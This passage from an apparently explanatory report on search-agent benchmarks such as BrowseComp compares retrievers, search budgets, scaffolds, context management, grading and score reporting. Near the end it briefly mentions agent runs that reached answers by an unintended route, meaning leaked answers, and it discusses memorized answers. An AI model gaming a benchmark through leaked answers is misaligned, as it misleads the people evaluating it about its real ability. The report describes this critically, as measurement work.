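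where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 100,195 documents, a word that appears in ten of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The barnacle question mentions an island, a novel and Portugal, but gives no names, so BM25 has very little to work with.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best retriever in the comparison, turns the query and every document each into a long list of numbers and ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. It can match "fishing cooperative" to a page about a fishermen's association. But one list has to represent the whole question, while the evidence is usually spread over several pages on different subjects. Even the top 1,000 results, 1% of the corpus, miss almost a quarter of the evidence. Having a language model reorder the top 100 results raised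 the share of the evidence in the top five from 14.5% to as much as 35.0%, still far from enough to check every clue.

Agents find much more of the evidence than a single search does because they write their own queries. When the full question was used as a BM25 query, the top 100 results included 4.7% of the evidence documents. With the same retriever, GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question and saw five results each time, or about 116 in total. These included 61.7% of the evidence documents. The number of results was similar, so the difference comes from the queries. GPT-5 could split up the question, use names it had found in earlier results, and try names it already knew.

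One search is still enough for some questions. Qwen3-32B, an open model that searched about once per question, answered 10.4% correctly with the embedding retriever and 1.0% with no retriever. A stronger model would probably have answered more questions correctly with a single search.

### The same model with different search tools

Chen and colleagues then ran each model with no retriever, with BM25 and with the embedding retriever. These are some of their results:

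| Model | No retriever | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

All six models date from 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between the columns will stay useful longer. Changing the retriever added between 10 and 21 points. Changing the model could add more. With BM25, GPT-5 scored 41 points higher than GPT-4.1, though some of that lead comes from questions GPT-5 could answer without a retriever. The order of the models also depends on the retriever. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-4.1 with BM25 but lower with the embedding retriever, so a ranking on a fixed corpus applies only to the retriever used.

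With a better retriever, GPT-5 also made one or two fewer searches per question, and the cost of running all 830 questions fell from $400 to $361.

In the most extreme version of this experiment, GPT-4.1 received all the labelled evidence for each question and did not have to search. Its accuracy rose to 93.5%, from 14.6% with BM25. People reviewed the questions it still got wrong and found that the documents contained the answers. GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model, so putting the evidence together must be fairly easy for most of these questions, and finding it must be the hard part. The experiment makes the reading easier than in a real run, because the model receives only relevant documents. *LiveBrowseComp* did the reverse and removed the evidence and gold documents from the index to see what agents could still answer.

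The evidence labels also make it possible to score citations. With the embedding retriever, GPT-5 retrieved 79.0% of the evidence documents and cited 61.1%. Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B retrieved similar shares of the evidence, 50.8% and 52.6%. Opus 4 cited more of it (36.7% against 29.3%) but gave fewer correct answers (36.1% against 42.9%). Someone who has to check every answer might still prefer Opus 4. This measure does not penalize irrelevant citations, and it lowers the score of an agent that cites only one of two pages with the same fact.

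Each agent also reported its confidence in its answer. *Calibration error* measures the gap between this confidence and the agent's accuracy. For GPT-4.1 with the embedding retriever it was 55 points, about the same as for an agent that is right 35% of the time but always reports 90% confidence. GPT-5's error was 9 points. Better search usually reduced the error, but o3's rose from 13 to 17 points. A model that is usually wrong can still have a low error if it reports low confidence. This is presumably why Opus 4 had an error of only 12 points without a retriever, even though it answered almost nothing correctly.

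Accuracy also depends on how much of each document the agent sees. In the standard set-up, a search shows only the first 512 tokens of each result, but the average document has about 5,200 words. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contains the answer in its first 512 tokens. When GPT-4.1 could open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, even though it opened fewer than two per question.

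*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares three scaffolds that search the same index. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% with Tongyi DeepResearch, 91.4% with OpenResearcher and 94.9% with the paper's own scaffold, which returns only the few most relevant lines of each passage, leaves out text the agent has already seen, and lets the agent request more text around anything interesting. Unlike the other two, it also reorders the results with a second retriever, so the comparison is not purely between scaffolds. An audit of a sample of these questions found errors in 5%, so a score of 94.9% leaves hardly any room for improvement.

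Some agents search without a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stored the corpus as ordinary files and let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search them with terminal commands such as grep, which finds every line containing an exact piece of text. Accuracy rose from 69.0% with the embedding retriever to 80.0%, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. With terminal commands, Sonnet solved 176 questions that it had failed with the retriever, and for 142 of these the retriever had returned at least one gold document. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from what the agent can do with a useful document, such as looking up one name in a long file. But the terminal agent also ran in Claude Code, a more elaborate scaffold, which may explain part of the gain.

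### The same model with different search budgets

A model's reasoning setting can change how much it searches. On its lowest setting, gpt-oss-20B made about two searches per BrowseComp-Plus question and scored 13.4% with the embedding retriever. On the medium setting it made about 14 and scored 29.9%, and on the highest it made about 24 and scored 34.6%. More searching seems to help, with smaller gains as the number of searches grows. Higher settings also make the model think longer, so searching may not account for the whole improvement.

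OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, a results page from November 2026, gives a more direct comparison on the live web. OpenRouter kept the model fixed and changed the search provider and the number of search turns allowed. The agents could read the excerpts in the search results but could not open pages.

| Model | Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
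| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 30.8% | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 29.4% | 52.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parallel | 43.7% | 60.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 46.7% | 60.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 41.8% | 59.0% | 77.8% |

For these two models, the search budget affects the score far more than the search provider does. Going from 1 turn to 25 added 53 points to Opus 5's score with Perplexity, while the best and worst providers were seven points apart at 25 turns. The provider can matter more for a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, scored 74.0% with Perplexity and 56.0% with Parallel at 25 turns.

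Which model scores higher also depends on the budget. With all three search providers that both models used, GPT-5.6 Sol led at 1 turn and Opus 5 led at 25. The larger budget was also more expensive, with Opus 5 and Perplexity costing 14 cents per question at 1 turn and 99 cents at 25.

An agent can send several queries in one turn. In the sample run that OpenRouter describes, the agent sent two searches in its only turn. OpenRouter's closest test of a single query is a mode that searches once for the question itself before the model starts. In this mode Opus 5 scored 11.0% with Perplexity and 12.0% with Exa, in line with the finding that a complete question makes a poor query. OpenRouter ran these tests at a lower reasoning setting than the others, which may have reduced the scores a little.

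OpenRouter sells access to models and search tools, so it benefits if customers believe that the choice of search configuration matters. The figures look plausible, but the ten highest scores are based on anywhere from 99 to 1,241 questions. A score of 78% on 99 questions has a margin of error of about eight points, and the page does not explain how OpenRouter chose the questions. Either factor could account for a gap of a few points between providers, but the gaps between budgets are much too large to explain this way.

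More seriously, the page reports no run without search. GPT-5.6 Sol's 42% to 47% at one turn might come from one or two excellent queries, from answers the model already knew, or from guesses that it confirmed with its one chance to search. At least one model has solved 44.5% of BrowseComp with no tools, given four attempts at each question, which makes it hard to accept OpenRouter's argument that live, multi-step search is hard to shortcut through memorization. Opus 5's 11% to 12% in the single-search mode suggests that memory contributes less for that model, since it was free to answer from memory there too. But irrelevant search results may have led it to abandon some correct answers, as seems to have happened to DeepSeek-R1 on the Chinese benchmark.

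These scores are also lower than those in announcements and on other leaderboards. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, about ten points above its best result here. An agent that can open pages and run code has an advantage over one that reads excerpts for 25 turns.

### Why agents fail with the same search engine

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave six open-weight models the same scaffold, embedding retriever and 128-turn limit on BrowseComp-Plus. They recorded which labelled documents each search returned.

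| Model | Accuracy | Gold documents found | Median searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

The most accurate model searched the least, and the least accurate searched the most. Accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the share of evidence a model had found within 25 searches (0.99), but only weakly with how much text it had accumulated (0.16). Correlations across six models are unreliable, but comparing models on the same question also suggests that finding the evidence matters. On the 366 questions where some models found a gold document and others did not, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

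Liu and Zhu conclude that more effort does not improve accuracy. OpenRouter found that a larger budget helped enormously, but it tested something different. It cut searches off, while Liu and Zhu mostly let agents stop when they liked. Agents given that choice stop when they have found the answer and keep going when they are lost, so harder questions tend to produce longer searches. Wrong runs contained about two to three times as many searches as correct ones. Liu and Zhu accept that failure may cause long searches rather than the other way round. Their correlation therefore doesn't show what would happen if the same agent had to stop earlier.

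They do estimate how a limit of 20 searches would have affected the results. Depending on the model, at most 86% to 92% of the correct answers would have remained, because the agent had found a gold document by then or got the answer without one. The true share could be lower, since an agent may use later searches to confirm an answer it would otherwise have rejected. Still, most later searches seem to achieve little. Between 77% and 94% of each model's searches added no new evidence, and agents rarely found evidence later if they had missed it early on.

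When an agent fails a question, Liu and Zhu call it a retrieval gap if the agent never found a gold document and a utilization gap if it did. The agent's accuracy can be written as

accuracy = r × u + (1 − r) × g

where r is the share of questions on which the agent finds a gold document, u is its accuracy on those questions, and g is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose that g is 2%. An agent with r = 80% and u = 85% scores about 68%, and so does one with r = 90% and u = 76%. The first agent needs better queries, while the second needs to read more carefully. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are a real example. They scored within a point of each other, but most of Kimi's errors came after it had found a gold document and most of DeepSeek's came without one. For five of the six models, the majority of errors were retrieval gaps.

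The two gaps are less distinct than their labels suggest. An agent is counted as having found a gold document once the document appears in the search results, even though the results show only its first 512 tokens. If the answer comes later and the agent doesn't open the document, this counts as a failure to use evidence, although the agent never saw that evidence. The formula also cannot separate skilful searching from memory. An agent that remembers the answer can search for it by name and will usually retrieve the gold document, which raises r. Liu and Zhu also acknowledge this.

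Some failures have more to do with the scaffold. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, nearly always because the text it had collected overflowed its context window. About one in nine of its searches also failed because the scaffold rejected the format of the query. With Vuong and colleagues' scaffold and a different retriever, the same model scored 80.1% instead of 52.2%. The two teams used different judge models, but this can hardly explain a 28-point difference.

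Liu and Zhu also suggest that almost a fifth of some models' wrong answers are "free" losses, so similar to the reference answer that they must differ only in formatting. This is doubtful because their measure gives "1987" and "1988" a similarity of 0.75, which counts a wrong year as a formatting error.

No search style worked best on every question. GLM 5.1 tended to settle on a candidate early and check it, whereas Kimi K2.6 tried many directions. GLM solved 109 questions that Kimi failed, and Kimi solved 68 that GLM failed. On one of those 68, GLM misread a clue about a border, chose a place in the wrong country and explained away all the evidence that did not fit. Kimi checked the possible places one at a time and found the right one with almost the same number of searches.

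### What changes in a larger collection

A corpus of 100,195 documents is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding general web pages until the corpus had 9.8 million documents. With complete questions, the share of the evidence in the embedding retriever's top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. BM25's share rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, probably because more documents give a better estimate of which words are rare. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the embedding retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the small corpus is adequate because the retrievers stayed in the same order. However, the two agents in this test made fewer than two searches per question, so the test is weak evidence about agents that make dozens.

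A larger corpus reduces accuracy much more for agents that search with terminal commands than for agents that use a retriever. In a sample of 100 questions, Li and colleagues found that when they doubled the corpus to 200,000 documents, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and it used more than twice as many commands. With 400,000 documents, accuracy fell to 37.5%. An exact search for a common phrase returns several times as many lines in the larger corpus, while a retriever still returns only its top five results. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026), which expands the corpus to a million documents, allows agents that use terminal commands 300 model calls and an hour and a half per question because scanning every file is slow. Limiting both kinds of agent to the same number of turns would not give them equal search budgets.

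Researchers have also tested BrowseComp's questions on document collections that weren't built around them. BrowseComp-Wikipedia consists of the 232 questions that can be answered from English Wikipedia alone. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues moved the questions to ClimbMix, an existing collection of 553 million web documents. Vuong and colleagues ran the same agents on both versions and on BrowseComp-Plus. The table shows their results for GPT-5.4 with their own scaffold, and the third and fourth columns are averages calculated from their figures.

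| Collection | Questions | Relevant documents per question | One relevant document in every | Accuracy | Relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 6.1 | 16,000 | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 1.7 | 3.6 million | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| ClimbMix version | 57 | 117 | 4.7 million | 68.4% | 20.4% |

Accuracy drops sharply outside the small corpus, but a larger collection does not always lower it further. GPT-5.4 did better on ClimbMix than on the Wikipedia collection, even though ClimbMix has about 90 times as many documents. Many web pages repeat the same facts, so an agent has over a hundred chances to find something useful in ClimbMix, compared with one or two in the Wikipedia collection. GPT-5.4 could answer 68.4% of the questions after finding only a fifth of the relevant documents because it needed just one copy of each fact. The share of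 relevant documents found is therefore a good measure of an agent's progress in BrowseComp-Plus, but not in a collection full of duplicates.

The three rows also contain different questions. The ClimbMix version includes only questions with support for every step in that corpus. The release that Vuong and colleagues used has only 57 questions, so the margin of error on 68.4% is about 12 points. Vuong and colleagues report that, for GPT-5.4, their scaffold's lead over OpenResearcher grows with the size of the collection, from 3.5 points to 8.6 and then 12.3, but the 12.3-point lead amounts to seven questions.

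*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, which introduced BrowseComp-Wikipedia, reports results that seem to renew the case for a single query. Before reading any pages, a language model plans a keyword search with the help of Wikipedia's categories, such as "1927 births". With Claude 4.6 Opus, a gold page came first for 9.7% of the questions and was among the first 100 pages for 36.1%. An agent that used the same model and searched Wikipedia repeatedly through Perplexity reached 2.6% and 32.3%. The paper searches an index of 25.6 million documents, about four times as many as in the index used by Vuong and colleagues, who left out redirects and pages of fewer than 200 characters.

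These results do not show that one query is enough. Parts of the paper describe a single query, but the instructions require the model to solve the puzzle internally first, search for its likely answer, and keep sending queries until it has used up its allowance of 100 pages. In the sample run, the first query to the article index already contains the answer's name, so the method partly measures what the model knew beforehand. Planned searches also do not always do better than repeated searching. With GPT-5.4, they found a gold page within 100 results for 18.5% of the questions, compared with 31.5% for repeated searching.

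Liu and Zhu also tested four of their models on the open web, with 200 questions from the original BrowseComp. GLM 5.1 scored 64.0%, ten points lower than on the fixed corpus, and made about 65 tool calls per question instead of about 22. Qwen3.5 fell from 55.2% to 30.5%. Tongyi DeepResearch fell less, from 52.2% to 42.5%, overtaking Qwen3.5. The two tests use different questions, and on the open web a language model judged which results were useful because nobody had labelled them. But retrieval gaps made up an even larger share of the errors there, between 68% and 88%, as one would expect when the few relevant pages are among billions of others.

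## Scoring answers and comparing published results

Two developers can test the same model with the same search engine and publish different scores, because each decides how long a run may last, how many agents work on each question and which model grades the answers. These choices can change a score by more than the gaps between today's leading models.

### From an answer to a point

BrowseComp prompts the agent to finish with an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. For the ferry question, the exact answer would be only the novel's title. A judge model then reads the question, the agent's response and the reference answer. OpenAI instructs the judge to pick out the final answer, compare it with the reference and reply "yes" or "no". The judge can allow a small margin for numbers but must not solve the question itself. The score is the share of questions with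 a "yes".

Answers get no partial credit. An agent that finds the rower and the novelist but picks the wrong one of her two books scores zero, the same as an agent that gives up after one search. A wrong answer scores zero whether the agent's stated confidence is 5% or 99%. Since a blank answer also scores zero, always guessing gives an agent its best chance of a high score. The stated confidence is still useful for measuring calibration error and for choosing between several answers.

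Judges can make mistakes even with short answers. A judge might reject a correct title because the agent gave it in Danish and the reference is in English. It might also accept "1924 or 1926" when the reference says 1924. If p is the agent's true accuracy, f the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and h the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

measured score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

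A judge's wrongful rejections matter more as agents improve. At 90% accuracy, rejecting 1 in 100 correct answers lowers the score by 0.9 points, while accepting 1 in 100 wrong answers raises it by only 0.1. At 10% accuracy, the same error rates lower the score by 0.1 points and raise it by 0.9.

Testers also use different judges. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic graded Claude Opus 5 with its own Opus 4.7. A judge may favour answers from a related model, though it has little scope to do so when it only has to compare two names or dates. A tester can check most of the risk by reading the rejected answers, which number only about 127 for an agent that scores 90% on BrowseComp.

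### BrowseComp scores since 2025

The table below lists the main results by date. The scores up to August 2025 come from a November 2025 compilation, Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*. For 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement give the developers' own figures. Steel.dev copies most of its scores from developers' announcements and records the settings. R&D World (2026) takes its figures for Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's system cards.

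| Date | System | One agent | Several agents | Settings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | | Research product | Wizwand |
| April 2025 | o3 | 49.7% | | With browsing | Wizwand |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | | Research product | Wizwand |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9% | | High reasoning setting | Wizwand |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | | | Steel.dev |
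| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | One agent: up to 10 million tokens, summaries from 50,000 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | | Search, browsing and Python | Steel.dev |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | 78.6% | | Discards its history when full | Steel.dev |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | | Extra-high reasoning setting | Steel.dev |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | Maximum effort | R&D World |
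| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | One agent: maximum effort, up to 10 million tokens | R&D World |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | Several agents: four in parallel | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | | Summaries from 300,000 tokens | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | | Up to 10 million tokens, summaries from 200,000 | Steel.dev |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | | Best result at any reasoning setting | OpenAI |
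| September 2026 | AREX-2 | 84.0% | | Up to 1,500 turns | Steel.dev |

The best single-agent score rose by 40 points in about 17 months. Models that anyone can download have kept pace, and Kimi K3 scored almost as high as GPT-6 Astra. AREX-2, which has only 27 billion parameters, slightly outscored Opus 4.6 from seven months earlier. Steel.dev last checked these entries before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026.

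Newer models do not always score higher. GPT-5 came out after ChatGPT agent but scored 14 points lower. ChatGPT agent is a complete product built for this kind of work, so the gap is weak evidence about the underlying models. Steel.dev lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.3%, below Opus 4.6, but that difference may come from a change of settings.

A comparison table in a launch announcement can hide such differences. OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 90.8%, the same figure Anthropic published, so it probably copied the number instead of running Opus 5 with its own tools. Copied figures can also differ between sources. R&D World lists Claude Mythos Preview at 87.9%, while Steel.dev lists it at 86.9%.

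### Making room for a longer search

Most of the recent scores depend on context management, which means summarising or discarding earlier steps. In Anthropic's method, *compaction*, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary. In its tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic triggered compaction at 50,000 tokens and let a run continue to 10 million tokens in total. If the 10 million limit counts each token once, an agent could summarise its work about 200 times before it had to answer.

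*Masking* is simpler. It leaves the agent's reasoning and its record of what it did in place but replaces old search results and page contents with a short placeholder. Zhang and colleagues kept the five most recent observations, so at turn t the agent sees

oᵢ if i ≥ t − 5, and otherwise a placeholder

where oᵢ is the text that came back at turn i. The agent can still reopen an old page, because the scaffold stores every page it has visited.

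*Discard-all* goes further and deletes the whole record of tool use when the text gets too long. Steel.dev reports that Qwen3.5 scored 78.6% with this method but only 69.0% with simple context folding, which removes earlier tool results to stay within the limit but keeps the rest. One possible reason is that a clean start frees the agent from a wrong theory it has been following for many searches. The method would then be partly a way of getting extra attempts. Context management made little difference for Kimi K3, which can read a million tokens at once. It scored 90.4% without any and 91.2% with compaction.

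Zhang and colleagues more carefully measured the effect of masking by keeping the scaffold and instructions the same. These are some of their results on BrowseComp-Plus, all with AgentIR-4B, a retriever trained for search agents.

| Model | Without masking | With masking | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.9% | 74.6% | 53.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 63.3% | 73.3% | 74.3 |
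| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 72.5% | 76.2% | 21.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 80.5% | 84.3% | 57.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 80.7% | 79.6% | 48.3 |

Masking frees room for more turns, which helps if the agent uses them to find something new. Models with middling scores gained the most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models already ignore stale text, so masking mainly risks removing something they need. They say the benefit collapses once a model scores above 70% without masking, but DeepSeek, which scored 80.5% without it, still gained 3.8 points. With the keyword retriever BM25, most gains were between six and seven points. Zhang and colleagues think BM25's search results contained too little useful evidence for masking to help much more.

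The same setting helps some models more than others, so it can change how they compare. Qwen3.6 leads Qwen3.5 by 9.6 points without masking and by 1.6 points with it. A developer that tunes context management for its own model and gives its competitors a standard version could report a large lead without having a better model.

The total token limit has a similar effect. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did not use its full allowance on most questions, but that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens helped substantially on very hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did not benefit from a larger limit. Comparing the two models at 10 million tokens would therefore favour Opus more than comparing them at 1 million. More reasoning does not always help. Anthropic turned off Opus 4.6's thinking mode for BrowseComp after finding that the model scored better without it.

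### Several agents and several attempts

In a multi-agent run, one model divides the question among copies of itself. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an *orchestrator* that could only start subagents and read their reports. Each subagent could search, open pages and run code, and had its own 200,000 tokens of working text. On the ferry question, one subagent might look for Olympic rowers who became translators while another looks for novelists who worked on ferries. The orchestrator would then only need to compare two short lists.

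Every model in the sources with scores for both one agent and several did better with several. The gain was 1.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, about 3 for Opus 4.6, 3.5 for Kimi K2.5, 4.2 for Opus 4.8 and 5.3 for Mythos 5. These differences can change the order of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Mythos 5 by 2.4 points with one agent but trails it by 1.1 with several.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from dividing up the work and how much from doing more of it. Opus 4.6's single agent had a limit of 10 million tokens, while its orchestrator had a limit of 1 million plus whatever its subagents used, so the two runs did not have equal budgets. Mythos 5's subagents worked asynchronously, so the orchestrator could continue without waiting for each one to finish. Natural 20's *mythos 5 just got released* reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, multi-agent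 runs gave the best trade-off between score and waiting time. Someone who pays by the token would need to compare score with cost instead.

Voting is another way to use extra computing power. The agent answers the same question several times from scratch, and the scaffold submits the most common answer. This works well when the wrong answers differ. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving a question on each of five attempts. If no two wrong answers are the same, the correct one wins if it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time. Picking at random when all five answers differ raises the chance of success to 71%. But if the agent always makes the same mistake, the correct answer needs three votes out of five, and the chance of success falls to 32%, lower than for a single attempt. Voting can therefore make an agent worse on questions with one tempting wrong answer, such as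 a companion paper to the barnacle paper.

Pass@5 for the same agent would be 92%, but a user who does not know the answer cannot get this benefit because they cannot tell which attempt to trust. A voted score measures a method the user could run, though it requires five attempts per question.

The scaffold can also submit the answer with the highest stated confidence. When OpenAI had Deep Research answer each BrowseComp question up to 64 times, this worked better than a majority vote. The agent's confidence figures were badly calibrated, but they were evidently higher when it was right than when it was wrong, and this method depends only on their order.

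### How large a gap has to be

Even with identical settings, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.7 percentage points for an agent that scores 90% on all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, and 6.9 points for one that scores 45% on a subset of 200. Testing on a subset is cheaper, but it is precise enough to show only large differences between agents.

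The margin of error for the difference between two scores is larger, because both scores are uncertain. Near 90%, it would be about 2.3 points if the scores were independent. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%, Opus 5's 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.4% are all within 1.1 points of each other, or about 14 questions, which is too close to tell which of the three is best.

A question-by-question comparison can detect smaller differences, because it ignores the questions that both models solve or both fail. If b is the number of questions that only the first model solved and c the number that only the second solved, the gap and its approximate margin are

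gap = (b − c)/n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c)/n

In Liu and Zhu's comparison of GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, GLM correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi got wrong, and Kimi correctly answered 68 that GLM got wrong. GLM's overall score was 4.9 percentage points higher. The margin of error on that gap is 3.1 points when calculated from these question-by-question results, compared with 4.3 points when calculated from the two overall scores alone. GLM's lead on these questions is therefore unlikely to be luck.

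The 14-question gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed its margin of error only if there were about 50 or fewer questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There would be about 208 such questions if the models' failures were unrelated. GLM and Kimi had about half as many as unrelated failures would predict. The same proportion here would give about 104 questions and a margin of 1.6 points, which is still larger than the gap. Even the full question-level results would probably not show which of the two models is better.

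Some of the uncertainty comes from the agent, which may solve a question in one run and fail it in the next. Suppose it always solves 80% of the questions, never solves 5%, and solves each of the other 15% two times out of three. Its average score is 90%, but single runs on the same 1,266 questions would vary by about 1 point either way. Averaging four runs halves this variation. It does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so a developer cannot reach a margin of half a point on other questions of the same kind just by repeating the test.

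Reporting the best of several runs biases the score slightly upward. OpenAI publishes the highest score from any reasoning setting. If five settings were equally good for the agent just described, the highest of the five scores would be about 0.6 points above their average by chance, which is close to the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. Anthropic also picked its settings for Opus 4.6 by their results on BrowseComp. Choosing the settings on a separate set of questions would avoid the bias.

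Small effects in research papers need the same caution. Zhang and colleagues report that masking lowered gpt-oss-120B's score on GAIA by 4.8 points, the largest loss in their study. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so the loss would be five questions. That is too small to show that masking harms the model, and so is Tongyi's loss of 1.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus.

### What a published score should state

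A developer can report a score in a footnote with enough detail for others to compare it with their own. Here is an example with invented figures: "Our agent scored 91.0%, averaged over three runs on all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, in October 2026. We used a single agent that could search, visit pages and run code. It started summarizing its context at 200,000 tokens and used 1.2 million tokens on average, with a limit of 10 million. We chose the settings on other questions, used GPT-5-mini as the judge and blocked known leak sites." Developers have all of this information when a test ends.

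The search budget matters most, since changing it has moved one model's score by more than 50 points. Context management makes a difference of around ten points, and the number of agents two to five. The search provider matters too, especially for weaker models. The judge and the handling of leaked answers usually have smaller effects. For example, Opus 4.6's single-agent score fell by only 0.24 points when Anthropic found three more runs that had reached the answer by an unintended route. Effects this small matter mainly when the scores being compared are less than a point apart.

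Developers could publish the numbers of the questions their agent solved, which would be more useful than a longer footnote. This would not reveal any answers, and other testers could then calculate b and c for any pair of models.

### What scores above 90% can still show

Mythos 5 scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, which means its answers to about 85 questions did not match the reference. If 5% of BrowseComp questions were faulty, as in the audited BrowseComp-Plus sample, and Mythos 5 was marked wrong on every faulty question, only about 22 of the 85 would be the agent's own errors. A better agent could raise the score by at most 6.7 points.

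Differences of several points are still informative when the settings match. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% is 3.5 points above Mythos 5's single-agent score, a larger gap than chance would explain. But the two companies used different scaffolds, and Mythos 5 gained more than 3.5 points just from working with subagents. To find out which model searches better, someone would have to run both with the same tools and limits.

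The hardest questions could form a smaller test that would be cheaper to run many times. A tester could take every question that at least one leading model failed, recheck the reference answers, and rerun all the models on those questions. Reusing the old runs would be unfair to the models whose failures decided which questions to include, because some of those failures were bad luck.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can still differ widely in how many tokens they use. Steel.dev records that Claude Mythos Preview scored about three points higher than Opus 4.6 with 4.9 times fewer tokens. For anyone who runs thousands of searches a day, the difference in tokens matters more than the difference in accuracy. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was 20 points more accurate than Opus 4.5 when both used the same number of tokens on average. Limiting the current leaders to 100,000 tokens instead of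 10 million would lower all their scores and probably spread them out again.

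## Finding out how much of a score is memory or leaked answers

The simplest way to find out how much an agent already knows is to ask it the same questions without its tools. *LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, first runs this test on four existing benchmarks. Its researchers are from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. They then tested how agents behave when the right pages are missing, and traced where the agents' search queries came from. They conclude that agents often use the web to confirm answers they already have in mind, which they call *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. To measure search without this advantage, they had people write 335 questions that depend on recent events.

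### Three tests for memory

In the first test, six models had four attempts at each question from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions in many subjects), without tools. Each model solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions from each benchmark at least once. MiniMax M2.5 scored highest on BrowseComp, with 44.5%, and Kimi K2.6 scored highest on BrowseComp-ZH, with 62.0%.

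These figures are pass@4, while most published scores count a single attempt. MiniMax's average closed-book accuracy on BrowseComp is between 11%, if it got each solved question right in only one of four attempts, and 44.5%, if it got them right in all four. Pass@4 is arguably the better measure of how much memory helps an agent that can search, because such an agent can check several guesses and keep the one that fits.

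The second test used BrowseComp-Plus, for which Chen and colleagues had labelled the pages that support each answer. The researchers removed all the labelled pages, so the agents could search only the hard negatives and irrelevant documents. The table shows pass@4.

| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
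| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
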